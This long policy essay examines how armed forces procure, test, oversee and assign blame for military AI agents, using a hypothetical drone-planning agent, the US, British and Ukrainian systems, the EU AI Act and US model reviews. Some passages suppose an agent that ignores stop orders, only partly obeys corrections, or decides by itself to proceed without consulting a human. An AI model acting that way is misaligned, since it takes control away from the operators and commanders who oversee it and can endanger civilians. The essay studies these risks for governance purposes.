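Government policy already covers part of this. A 2022 US defence department plan called for standard contract language on independent testing, performance monitoring, and remedies when the department can't use a system in line with its ethical principles, according to Goussac and Boulanin. JSP 936 recommends that contracts address access to data, algorithms and models throughout a system's life, and settle who owns them. The directive words this recommendation as a "should", meaning good practice, while its rule on performance targets is a "must". A British project could therefore comply if its planner was well tested, even if the project had no right to the data needed to test the next version.

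The standard British contract conditions don't fill the gap. CSIS points out that they were written for patents, designs and technical documents. They don't cover training data, evaluation datasets or model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). An army could own the planner's manual and still lack what it needs to move to another supplier. CSIS recommends new clauses on data rights, continuity, portability and disclosure of the supply chain.

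Even a complete set of terms binds only the firms that sign it, and the AI firm in the farmhouse case had no contract with the army. The agency can require the contractor to obtain the same promises from the AI firm and show them to the agency before delivery. If the AI firm refuses, a fixed copy of the model, like the one Anthropic supplied to the Pentagon, would at least prevent unannounced updates. The agency would still need a way to learn of flaws the AI firm discovers later.

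If the army always pays for retests, the supplier can change the planner as often as it likes, but if the supplier always pays, it may put off useful repairs. A reasonable compromise is for each side to pay to retest the changes it requests, with a separate budget for urgent security fixes. Any restrictions on use belong in the same document, including an "any lawful use" term if the government insists on one.

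### The legal review of new weapons

International law adds another check for some military agents before use. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The duty binds states that have joined the protocol. The United States hasn't, but it reviews new weapons under its own policy.

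Each state reviews its own weapons, and Article 36 lets it choose the reviewers. No international body approves the results. In Britain, military lawyers at the Ministry of Defence's Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre conduct the reviews. In the United States, lawyers from the service acquiring the weapon generally do so. A state that buys a weapon from abroad must still reach its own conclusion rather than simply adopt the seller's.

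The river-crossing planner might never be reviewed. Article 36 doesn't define "new" or "weapon, means or method of warfare", and Goussac and Boulanin note that some military AI may fall outside it. A planner for unarmed surveillance drones could be one example. If the army later uses the planner's assessments to direct artillery, the case for a review becomes much stronger, but by then the purchase is complete and nobody may think to request one. Updates raise the same problem because it is unclear how much a model must change before it counts as new.

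The procurement agency can reduce both problems by listing in advance the changes that require the lawyers to review the planner again, such as a link to a weapon, a new type of target or a new model. Goussac and Boulanin suggest that contracts provide for repeated assessments and oblige suppliers to hand over the documents that reviewers need. The lawyers also need the test results, because they can't judge from a specification whether an agent can tell a fishing boat from a military one. A favourable legal review still wouldn't show that the planner stops when ordered, because its use could be lawful in principle even if its stop function failed 1 time in 50.

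### The United States, Britain and Ukraine

All three countries have tried to buy military AI faster, but they have put the checks in different places.

The United States has detailed written rules but is also under strong pressure to move quickly. Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, requires realistic testing and approval by senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. It probably wouldn't cover an unarmed planner. In 2023 the Replicator programme set out to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, using a purchasing route that avoids the usual federal regulations. Hegseth went further in his memorandum of 9 January 2026, which ordered "any lawful use" terms, and told the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. Goussac and Boulanin couldn't establish from public documents how the older safeguards are supposed to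 work on the new timetable.

Britain has made specific people responsible for the process. Under JSP 936, each major defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, or RAISO, and its board must send an annual statement of assurance to one of the ministry's most senior officials. When an AI system passes from the buyers to the users, the users' RAISO must understand and accept the risk. This requirement is useful to the planner because it prevents the agency from delivering a system with risks the army doesn't know about.

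But a RAISO isn't responsible for the stop test. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), the first annual report on the role, RAISOs don't act as "developers, testers, or certifiers" and aren't responsible for assuring individual systems. They make sure that somebody does this work. The report lists 17 organisations with a RAISO, and in their statements all of them named a shortage of qualified staff as the biggest challenge. Some also said they urgently needed more consistent contract terms. A RAISO with too few testers can sign a statement about a well-designed process that few projects have the staff to follow.

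Another weakness of JSP 936 is how it decides who approves a project. The riskiest projects go to a top official or a minister, while less risky ones stay within the organisation. The risk rating depends on the risk that remains if the controls are "working as intended". One of the planner's controls is the stop function. A project team could assume that it works, give the planner a low rating, and so avoid the senior officials who might have asked for proof. The directive does single out AI that uses force or is novel or contentious for special attention. It would still be safer to count a control towards a lower rating only after the planner has passed the test of that control.

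Ukraine has moved procurement closest to the front. Since 2025, military units have been able to choose from more than 1,000 products in an online marketplace run by Brave1, a state programme that connects the armed forces with technology firms. A unit that operates drones can therefore make the choice that a procurement agency would otherwise make. Such a unit knows what it needs and hears quickly when something fails, but it is unlikely to have time for 299 trials, and it would be wasteful for every unit to repeat them. Brave1 is better placed to test each version once for all its buyers. Products reportedly go through a legal and ethical review before Brave1 funds or markets them, but Goussac and Boulanin found few public details of how the review works. Ukraine's digital ministry has said that it doesn't intend to propose regulation of military AI because it wants to avoid slowing innovation.

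Combining these approaches looks better than using any one of them alone. A central body would test each version, as Brave1 could; a named officer would accept the remaining risk, as in Britain; and senior officials would approve the most dangerous uses, as in the United States.

### Buying quickly without dropping the duties

There is a strong case for buying AI faster than traditional procurement allows, because that process suits aircraft and ships, which take years to build and change slowly. Planning for the F-35 fighter began in the mid-1990s, and the first aircraft arrived in 2011. British contracts worth more than £20 million used to take 6.5 years on average to award, according to CSIS, whereas AI firms measure their product cycles in weeks or months. In Ukraine, an advantage from new software can disappear within months as the enemy finds a countermeasure. Delay can also endanger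 soldiers, who without the planner may have to watch the river crossing in person.

British ministers and defence chiefs made this case in the Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), a letter to everyone in defence that warned that the country could lose its operational advantage. They gave a new Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce four tasks, including fielding swarms of AI-enabled uncrewed systems, which are closely related to the drone planner. The taskforce's leaders have "the authority to move quickly", according to *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*.

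Goussac and Boulanin accept that armed forces have reasons to buy quickly, but argue that faster procurement methods can also be used to implement control duties. Regular talks with suppliers let the procurement agency question whether it needs the product. Buying in small steps means a named person has to decide more often whether to continue. New ways of checking AI can build testing capacity that can be reused for later purchases. Goussac and Boulanin add that the reforms have these effects only if states design them to, and that buying in small steps can otherwise spread responsibility across many quick decisions.

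This argument is plausible but not yet proven. The three case studies show that the reforms and the duties are compatible in principle, but none includes a programme that demonstrably bought an agent quickly and kept all the duties.

The stop test's simulated trials would fit easily within the three-month route that Britain has had since April 2026 for buying software and AI. Even 2,995 trials of ten minutes each would take ten simulators only about 50 hours. Writing realistic scenarios, checking the simulator against real flights and finding qualified testers would take longer, but an agency can do most of that work before any particular purchase and reuse it for the next one. Britain has made a start with its AI Model Arena, a pilot platform that tests models against military benchmarks, although CSIS notes that it lacks permanent status and a defined way to feed its results into checks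 after deployment. The Ministry of Defence also plans to explore, with the government's AI Security Institute, ways to evaluate any supplier's model rapidly.

Some duties can't be sped up, because operators need time to learn how the planner behaves and a rare failure may appear only after months of use. An army that can't wait could limit what the planner may do until there is more evidence. After 299 clean trials, the army might let the planner fly two unarmed drones on the army's side of the river, with an operator who has no other task. The planner could fly all eight after 2,995 clean trials and a few months of field records, if the version hasn't changed.

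## What commanders and other operators can fairly be held to

After the army accepts the planner, the officer on watch has to control it. If a drone hurts somebody, an inquiry will probably start with that officer, who gave the last order and is easy to find. Whether the officer deserves blame depends on what the job required and whether anyone could have done it in the circumstances.

### Six duties and what they need

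At the river crossing the officer has six control duties, and each depends on something that other people must supply.

| Duty | What the officer does | What the officer needs first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Set the mission limits | Names the area, the end time and what counts as a threat | Test results showing which orders the planner misreads |
| Grant and withdraw permissions | Lets the drones move closer but not alert other units | Limits on tools that the planner can't get around |
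| Monitor | Watches what each drone is doing | A display of actual behaviour, and few enough drones to watch |
| Correct | Orders a drone to ignore a decoy | A sign that the drone obeyed, not just that it received the order |
| Stop | Orders the formation to hold position | A stop function that passed its test, and the right to use it without asking |
| Report | Sends the agency the log and an account of any failure | A log to send, and protection for honest reports |

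*Governing AI Technologies in Military Systems from the Bottom Up* (Nadibaidze, 2025) draws on surveys and interviews with military, legal and technical experts. It treats people as having agency over a military AI system if they can foresee what it will do, decide in time, and act to affect its use. Foresight requires information and training, and effective action requires authority and working controls. An officer who lacks any of these can be assigned the duty but cannot fulfil it. The same is true of a hospital or bank that runs an agent, although in those settings EU law gives the "deployer" some of these duties.

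Whether the officer has enough time depends partly on how many checkpoints are needed and how long each one takes. Suppose each of the eight drones needs a three-minute checkpoint every half hour. That makes 16 checkpoints an hour, which take 48 minutes and leave the officer 12 for everything else. If the officer then misses a drone that strays, the fault lies mostly with whoever assigned eight drones to one person.

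The other conditions work similarly. An officer can fairly be held responsible for a drone that only partly obeys a correction if they ignored an alert about it, but not if the screen showed only "order received". An officer who needs a colonel's permission to stop the formation can be held responsible for how quickly they asked, but not for how quickly the colonel replied.

Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, warns that faster deployment means operators rehearse fewer situations in training, particularly ones with jamming or false signals. Kreps also reports that NATO members apply different confidence thresholds and rules to their AI systems. One team might therefore fire on a system's recommendation while an allied team with the same data waits for a person to check the recommendation. This makes fault hard to judge, because a court usually compares the accused with a reasonable officer,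 and two careful officers could make opposite decisions.

Kreps proposes a common rule of acting at once when the system's confidence is high, having a person review medium-confidence results, and collecting more intelligence when confidence is low. This would give courts and officers a standard, but the thresholds should depend on how often the system was right in tests, because an agent that an enemy has fed false data can give wrong results with high confidence.

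Missing conditions shouldn't excuse every failure. An officer who mutes the alerts, or sends the planner into jamming it was never tested in, has created the problem. A senior commander who knows that the watch is overloaded and does nothing has also failed in their duty.

### What the Pentagon asks of its commanders

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon policy that requires senior approval for some autonomous weapons, also puts duties on the people who use them. The January 2023 text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires the following:

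- Anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon must use "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement.
- Combatant commanders, the senior officers who run US operations, must use it in line with its design, testing, operator training and approval. Some changes of use need fresh approval.
- The armed services must certify that operators have the training to exercise judgment over the use of force, and must keep teaching them what the weapon can't do.
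- Designers must make the controls easy to understand, show the weapon's status and provide clear ways to switch functions off.

These rules deal well with training and information but do less to ensure that operators have enough time to act. The directive requires weapons it classes as "operator-supervised" to let their operators intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but the rules do not limit how many such weapons one person may supervise.

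The directive's central standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", is also hard to apply to an individual. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that the phrase has no agreed definition, and that US diplomats described it in 2016 as deliberately vague because the right level depends on the situation. Such vagueness is reasonable for a policy covering everything from missile defence to armed drones. But an officer can't tell from the standard whether two minutes of thought before a strike is enough, so somebody has to write a more specific rule for each weapon.

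In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm to attack a particular tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, and it isn't clear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. If they do so and break the law of war, it is also unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible. A specific rule would help here too. If the army required commanders to state in every such order what the swarm should do when the formation breaks up, it would be easy to prove that a commander who left this out had failed in a duty.

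The directive excludes unarmed platforms and systems that aren't weapon systems, so it doesn't protect or bind the officer at the river crossing. Just Security finds it unclear where agents that plan operations and propose actions would fall. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor feeds and selects targets should count as a weapon system. This seems sensible, since a commander who acts on a bad recommendation can kill as many people as one who fires a faulty missile. Classifying the software this way would also entitle its users to certified training.

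The Pentagon may have already changed its rules. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the department 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. In July, Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* still gave January 2023 as the date of the last update. The deadline passed on 3 September, and a revision could change any of the duties above. Senator Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days was long enough to analyze the risks to US troops, and asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, including incidents caused by targeting recommendations.

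The sentence in the memorandum that makes commanders "responsible and accountable" covers obligations on censorship, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy. It doesn't specify who is accountable for a strike on the wrong building. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes the memorandum more broadly, as placing accountability for AI use in the military chain of command. Congress may add a rule on lethal force. Senator Mark Kelly put a provision into the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over it, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*.

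### Command responsibility needs a subordinate's crime

The best-known legal doctrine for holding commanders accountable is command responsibility, under which they answer for crimes their troops commit. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, sets out the rule, and a prosecutor has to prove every element of it. Suppose the army has since linked the planner to its artillery, and the planner directs fire at a civilian truck.

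| Element for a military commander | Soldiers shoot prisoners | The planner directs fire at a civilian truck |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The accused was a commander, or effectively acted as one | Yes | Yes |
| The commander had effective control of the forces | Yes, if the soldiers obeyed orders | Doubtful, since "forces" means people |
| The forces committed a crime that the Court can try | Yes, a war crime | No, software can't commit one |
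| The commander knew, or should have known, of the crime | Yes, if reports had come in | The commander could know only of an error rate |
| The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish it | Yes, if nothing happened | Prevention makes sense, punishment doesn't |
| The crime resulted from the failure to control the forces properly | Has to be shown | No crime for the failure to cause |

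The first problem is with the third element. The crimes in the Statute generally require intent and knowledge, and the Court can try only human beings. If no subordinate committed a crime, the commander cannot have ignored one, however badly they supervised the planner.

Article 28 still applies when a person uses an agent to commit a crime. If a lieutenant tells the planner to treat every truck as hostile and the captain lets it go on, the captain can be guilty under the ordinary rule. Civilian superiors, such as a ministry official who runs an agent, have more protection because the prosecutor must show that they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded clear information about them.

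Convicting commanders for their subordinates' crimes is difficult even when the subordinates are human. In 2018 the International Criminal Court's appeals judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese commander whose troops had committed murder and rape in a neighbouring country. They held, among other things, that the trial judges had paid too little attention to the limits on what a remote commander could do. The United States hasn't joined the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the Court, but customary international law contains a similar rule on command responsibility.

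### Charging commanders with their own choices

A charge that fits agents better concerns the commander's own decision to use an unreliable system. Nobody else has to have committed a crime.

Suppose the agency's tests showed that 1 of every 20 targets the planner marked as military was a civilian vehicle, and the commander knew this but let the planner direct artillery without further checks. Over 100 targets, the commander should expect five such mistakes. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4 per cent.

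It is uncertain whether this would be a war crime. Under the Rome Statute, the accused must usually intend the harm or know that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". A 5 per cent risk in a single strike is far below that standard, but over 100 such strikes harm is almost certain, and it isn't settled whether a court should consider the single strike or the whole series. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a lower standard in its 2003 judgment on Stanislav Galić, who commanded forces besieging Sarajevo. It accepted that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians.

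National military law also covers less serious failures. American service members can be guilty of dereliction if they neglect a duty they knew or should have known about, even if nobody is hurt. A written list of control duties makes this charge much easier to prove because it names specific acts, such as attending a checkpoint, that can be verified. The maximum penalties for simple neglect are modest, which seems fair for a mistake that did no harm.

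It matters more to the victims that somebody compensates them. Rebecca Crootof's *War Torts* (2016) proposes that states should be liable for serious violations of the law of war even if no individual acted with criminal intent. This would help the people in the truck but do little to discourage a reckless officer, so it works best alongside individual penalties.

Punishing recklessness may lead officers to avoid agents altogether, including those that are safer than people. A court should therefore consider what alternatives the commander had. If human observers at the same crossing would have misidentified 1 vehicle in 10, a commander who used the planner may have made the more careful choice. The charge makes sense for a commander who ignored a safer option or should have called off the attack.

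### Is there anyone left to blame?

Some philosophers think that no such charge would be fair. Andreas Matthias, who introduced the term "responsibility gap" in a 2004 article of that name, argued that people are responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control its behaviour. A machine that learns while it operates changes its own behaviour, so eventually neither its maker nor its operator meets this condition. The planner raises a milder version of the problem, because its picture of the battlefield changes throughout the mission even if its underlying model is fixed.

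Robert Sparrow turned this into an argument against autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007):

1. For a war to be fought justly, somebody must be justly answerable for the deaths in it.
2. The designers aren't answerable for what a truly autonomous weapon decides, because they couldn't predict it and may have warned the buyer.
3. The commander isn't answerable, because the weapon chose the target.
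4. The weapon isn't answerable, because nobody can meaningfully punish a machine.
5. So nobody is answerable, and using the weapon is wrong.

Few people dispute that punishing a machine is pointless, so most replies concern the other premises. The weakest is probably the claim about commanders. Someone who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground is responsible if it bites a child, even without having predicted which child it would bite. Similarly, a commander decides whether, where and within what limits to use the planner, and can know from tests roughly how often it fails. Relatedly, Marcus Schulzke argues in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013) that armed forces already spread responsibility across levels of command, and that when weapons act within that system, their creators and the superiors who constrain them remain answerable.

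The claim about designers holds only if they were honest. A developer that conceals a known failure is responsible for it no matter how autonomous the weapon is.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller challenge the first premise in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016). Engineers build bridges to an agreed tolerance for failure, and a bridge built within that tolerance may still collapse without anyone being to blame. They argue that killer robots could be acceptable on similar terms. War already includes deaths from faulty shells for which nobody is culpable. This reply is convincing as long as a named person set the tolerance and can be questioned about it. Otherwise, people could use "within tolerance" to excuse any number of deaths.

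These replies don't close the gap completely, because some deaths will still occur even when everyone has done their duty. But the remaining gap is much smaller than the one Sparrow described, and compensation can address part of it.

### The moral crumple zone

An organisation under pressure to blame someone often blames the wrong person. The philosopher John Danaher warned in 2016 of a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish somebody for harm a robot caused, find no suitable target and may settle for a scapegoat.

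In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how the nearest human usually takes the blame for a system that they barely controlled. This protects the system and its designers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which many accounts attributed to the operators' mistakes. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room made it appear closed, because the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The planner's "order received" message could mislead an officer in the same way.

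Kreps describes how the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. Investigators concluded that the ship's Aegis combat system had worked as designed and that the crew had misread ambiguous signals under stress. Even if they were right, the display's design is part of the problem if trained people misread it under the kind of stress it was built for.

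To judge whether an officer is being charged fairly or is taking the blame for a system's failure, investigators can ask whether another competent officer with the same training, screen and workload would have done better. If not, punishing this officer won't prevent the next accident. Britain's rule for self-driving cars offers similar protection, because the person in the seat becomes responsible only after having enough time to take over. The Pentagon's promise to keep commanders in charge when they use its Agent Network includes no such condition.

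### Does the person who approves a strike still judge anything?

Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* that even an officer with enough time may exercise very little judgment when language-model agents perform data fusion and battle management. Data fusion combines sensor feeds and reports into one picture, and battle management assigns sensors and weapons. The "kill chain" is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.

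Davidovic identifies four features that make these agents useful and also take decisions away from people.

- **Initiative.** The agent decides when to collect more data and when to ask a human. If it remembers that tree shade once altered a vehicle's colour, it might accept a lower level of confidence and carry on without asking.
- **Interpretation.** It makes sense of raw reports, and of its own instructions, in ways that people can't easily trace.
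- **Pursuit of goals.** It breaks a commander's intent into smaller goals and reorders them as the situation changes.
- **Memory.** It may treat two situations differently because of past observations, even though they look identical to the officer.

Davidovic's minimum standard is that human judgment must be part of the explanation for what happened. The choice of one target over another depends largely on the data. If an agent selected and interpreted that data, the officer's approval explains very little of the choice. Davidovic compares the officer to a prosecutor who charges an innocent person because the police left out an alibi supported by video. The prosecutor signed the papers, but the police's omission explains the mistake.

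Davidovic thinks that having people test the agent beforehand doesn't solve this, because their judgment is too far removed from the particular strike. Live supervision doesn't solve it either, since only another AI system could keep up, and people would then be judging that system instead of the target. Davidovic says that relying on a final human sign-off would be "little more than window-dressing". Davidovic also considers a ban unrealistic, and recommends better testing, safeguards that no language model interprets, and limits on how remote human judgment may become.

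The natural objection is that commanders have always relied on information that other people selected. A general may read a one-page summary that intelligence staff wrote from hundreds of reports. If relying on such a selection means that a commander isn't exercising judgment, then most generals stopped exercising judgment long before AI. Davidovic's comparison involves a human police officer, so it illustrates a danger of filtered information in general.

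But staff differ from agents in ways that affect who can fairly be blamed. The police officer who hid the alibi can be questioned and disciplined, but with an agent there is nobody in that position. A commander also learns over months which analysts exaggerate. And ten analysts will tend to make different mistakes, while ten copies of one model may all make the same one, so a second copy is a poor check on the first. However, investigators can test an agent in a way they can't test a tired analyst, by putting the missing report back, running the agent again and seeing whether its recommendation changes.

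Davidovic goes too far in saying that a model would have to interpret even coded rules about when to consult a human. Separate software could block any request for artillery that lacked confirmation from two kinds of sensor, and Davidovic's own recommendations include such safeguards. The argument is also conceptual, with no experiments, and Davidovic acknowledges that no public evidence shows that the main example, the defence firm Anduril's battle-management product Lattice, runs on a language model.

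An officer's approval doesn't by itself seem to be evidence of judgment. An army could measure how reliable its officers' approvals are by giving them exercises in which the agent has left out something important, then counting how often they notice. If they catch 9 omissions in 10, the approval is a safeguard and the officer can fairly answer for it. If they catch 1 in 10, the army should assign the responsibility to the people who choose and test what the agent shows officers.

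### One target every 86 seconds

The 2026 war with Iran made these questions urgent. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, the Palantir system, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That is an average of about one target every 86 seconds. Maven grew out of a Pentagon project to detect objects in drone video. Kreps notes that the project went from training an algorithm to live operations in under a year.

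Teams work in parallel, and the time available for each target grows with the number of teams, so a team may have spent more than 86 seconds on a target.

| Teams working around the clock | Average time per target for each team |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 86 seconds |
| 20 | 29 minutes |
| 100 | 2 hours 24 minutes |

Some targets may also have been on lists that staff had checked before the war. An air base that analysts have watched for years needs less new work than a missile launcher that appeared ten minutes ago, and an average hides the difference. The figure does not show what Maven contributed to each strike, or whether haste caused any particular error, such as the strike on a school in Minab.

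If a proper check takes one team 30 minutes, checking 1,000 targets takes 500 hours of team time. Finishing in 24 hours would require 21 teams working without a break, or 63 teams each working an eight-hour shift. Final approval could also become a bottleneck. If one senior officer had to approve every target, that officer would have had no more than 86 seconds for each, even without sleeping, however many teams had worked on them.

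An inquiry into whether the people involved did their duty would need to know how many reviewers there were, how long they spent on the new targets and how many they rejected. A rejection rate near zero could mean that the recommendations were excellent or that nobody was really checking. Reviewers could fairly be held responsible for missing what a careful person would have noticed in the time they had. If that time was too short, the inquiry should question the commander who set the pace and decided how many reviewers to assign.

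## Independent checks by national regulators

A national regulator is useful partly because it has no stake in the purchase of the AI planner, whereas a failed test would embarrass the people at the procurement agency who chose it. An army that investigates its own strike has a similar conflict of interest, since it may not want to question the commander who set the pace of operations.

A regulator can also do things that the other parties can't. Suppose the army, the navy and the border police all buy the planner. A regulator can set one pass mark for stop orders instead of leaving each service to choose its own. If one drone in each service ignores a stop order, each service may see only an odd incident, but a regulator that audits all three can see the pattern. It can then ground that version of the planner everywhere, while a commander can ground only eight drones. A regulator can also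 penalise a contractor for hiding test results, whereas an agency that needs the same contractor for repairs may prefer to keep quiet.

To check an AI system, a regulator needs access to the system and its records, enough expertise to understand them, the legal power to act, and independence from whoever wants the system deployed. Lacking any one of these can make the others ineffective. An expert inspector with no right to see the logs has to rely on the contractor's account. Even with full access to the logs, an inspector who has no power to halt the system can only report problems.

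### How the EU's AI Act divides the work

The EU's AI Act divides control duties between providers, who supply a system, and deployers, who use it. Most of these duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring, policing or border control. Article 16 lists the provider's duties and Article 26 the deployer's. If the border police used the planner to detect people crossing the river, the planner would probably be high-risk, and the duties would be roughly as follows.

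| Stage | Provider (the contractor) | Deployer (the border police) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before use | Manages the risks, tests the planner, writes the instructions and declares that it meets the Act's requirements | Assigns trained people to oversee it and gives them the authority to do so |
| During use | Monitors performance and keeps any logs it controls | Follows the instructions, watches the planner and keeps its own logs for at least six months |
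| When something goes wrong | Corrects, withdraws or recalls the planner | Suspends use and tells the provider and the regulator |

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, an organisation becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. If the border police bought a planner made for counting deer and used it to look for migrants, they would take on all the provider's duties. The original maker would have to give them the information they needed, unless it had clearly stated that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system.

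The same article would have helped in the farmhouse accident. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its component suppliers, covering the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The Act doesn't specifically require the agreement to include notice of model updates, but a contractor could hardly keep its risk assessment accurate without such notice.

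National authorities can demand documents and training data, and can ask for source code if other checks aren't enough. They can order a firm to withdraw a system, and the fine for neglecting the duties in Article 16 or 26 can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. But for most types of high-risk system, providers assess their own compliance before sale, so the regulator's main chance to catch a bad system comes after people have started using it.

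The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which came into force six days earlier, postponed them. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note by the law firm Cuatrecasas, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as the border police's planner, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The amendments also clarify a grace period for systems already on the market. A firm that sells one unit before the deadline can generally keep selling the same type until it changes the design significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must eventually comply anyway. The amendments strengthen enforcement in one respect, by giving the EU's AI Office a larger role, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains.

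### The military exclusion

Article 2(3) excludes AI systems from the Act when they are supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This applies to any type of organisation, so a private contractor working only for the army is also outside the Act. If the army lent its planner to the border police, the Act would cover that use. A civil regulator would then oversee the police's use of the software but not the army's, even if both used it over the same river.

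The usual justification for excluding military systems from the EU's AI Act is that national security belongs to the member states and that the law of war has its own rules. That is a good reason to keep the EU's regulators out of military operations, but it doesn't justify having no regulator, especially since the planner is more dangerous when the army uses it than when the police do. A ministry could adopt the Act's division of duties by copying Articles 16, 25 and 26 into its contracts, but it would then decide whether to enforce them against its own supplier and staff.

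### Inspectors inside the defence ministry

In Britain and the United States, most of the checking of military agents falls to bodies within the defence ministry.

| Body | What it checks | Can it halt use? | Who is above it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain's Defence Safety Authority | Whether military equipment and activities are safe, and why accidents happened | Yes, on safety grounds | The defence secretary |
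| The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | Whether major systems work in realistic combat conditions | No, but full production of a major weapon has to wait for the director's report | The Secretary of War, though the director also reports to Congress |
| The Pentagon's inspector general | Waste, fraud, misconduct and failures anywhere in the department | No, only recommend changes | The Secretary of War, though the inspector general also reports to Congress |

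The Defence Safety Authority is closest to a regulator, since it writes rules, inspects, investigates and can stop an activity. It would be well placed to ask whether the planner might fly a drone into a farmhouse. A safety body would have less obvious reason to ask whether the planner understands "threat" as an officer does, at least until a misunderstanding injured someone. Britain's Responsible AI Senior Officers don't certify individual systems, so tests of how a British planner interprets orders could easily go without an outside check.

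The US test office has a different gap, because it automatically oversees only the largest programmes. The planner's real counterpart came out of a prize challenge that is small by Pentagon standards, so the director might have to choose to add it. It would be better to base automatic oversight on what the software can do, since an agent that directs eight drones needs a realistic test regardless of the programme's cost.

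The office also has fewer people to do this since Hegseth cut its staff from 94 to 46 in May 2025. He said much of its work duplicated other testing, and expected the cut to save about $300 million a year. The armed services run most of the tests and the office reviews their plans and results, so halving its staff needn't halve the number of tests. But it oversees more than 200 programmes with fewer than one person for every four, so its reviewers will probably read the summary of a stop test and not the logs.

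The Pentagon's inspector general can investigate almost anything, but the defense secretary may block an audit that touches operational plans or intelligence, as long as Congress is notified. The legal protections against dismissal are also weaker than they look. In January 2025 Trump dismissed the inspector general, Robert Storch, and more than a dozen others without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law required. A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate anyone. An inspector general who wants to keep the job now has a reason to hesitate before challenging an AI agent that the White House wants in service quickly.

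### Washington's power to hold back a model

The strongest American checks on AI in 2026 applied to the models inside agents and came from the White House and the Commerce Department. On 2 June, Trump signed an order directing agencies to design a voluntary framework for working with developers of the most capable models before release (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, 2026). A developer can give the government up to 30 days to assess a model. Fenwick notes in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that this period comes before the developer shares the model with trusted partners, so the public may wait longer.

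According to Just Security, the National Security Agency is to work with other agencies on a classified test of hacking ability that will determine which models the framework covers. The test has little to do with whether an agent obeys orders, so a model that misreads the order "hold" could still pass easily.

According to Lawfare, an earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, and critics feared that a voluntary review could become licensing. The final order says it doesn't authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

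On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the directive as aimed at foreign use, but the public lost access to both models until 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

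*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that these steps amount to licensing. No rule obliged OpenAI to ask permission, but it had good reason to treat a request as an order because the government had just taken a competitor's products off the market. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same conclusion. ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* is more favourable. It quotes Kristian Stout, who praised the order for not requiring "a federal permission slip" for every model but also warned that the review could turn into gatekeeping.

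The argument is convincing about power but weaker as a description of a settled system, because it rests on one forced withdrawal and one delay that a company agreed to. The Center for American Progress also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

If this is licensing, though, it lacks most of what makes a licence fair. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but hadn't published it by mid-October. Conner (2026) wrote then, in *The Many Open Questions*, that it was unclear which models the framework covered. Developers can't prepare for a standard they haven't seen, and outsiders can't tell whether officials treat competitors alike. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, criticises the order for relying on broad executive discretion and avoiding ordinary rulemaking.

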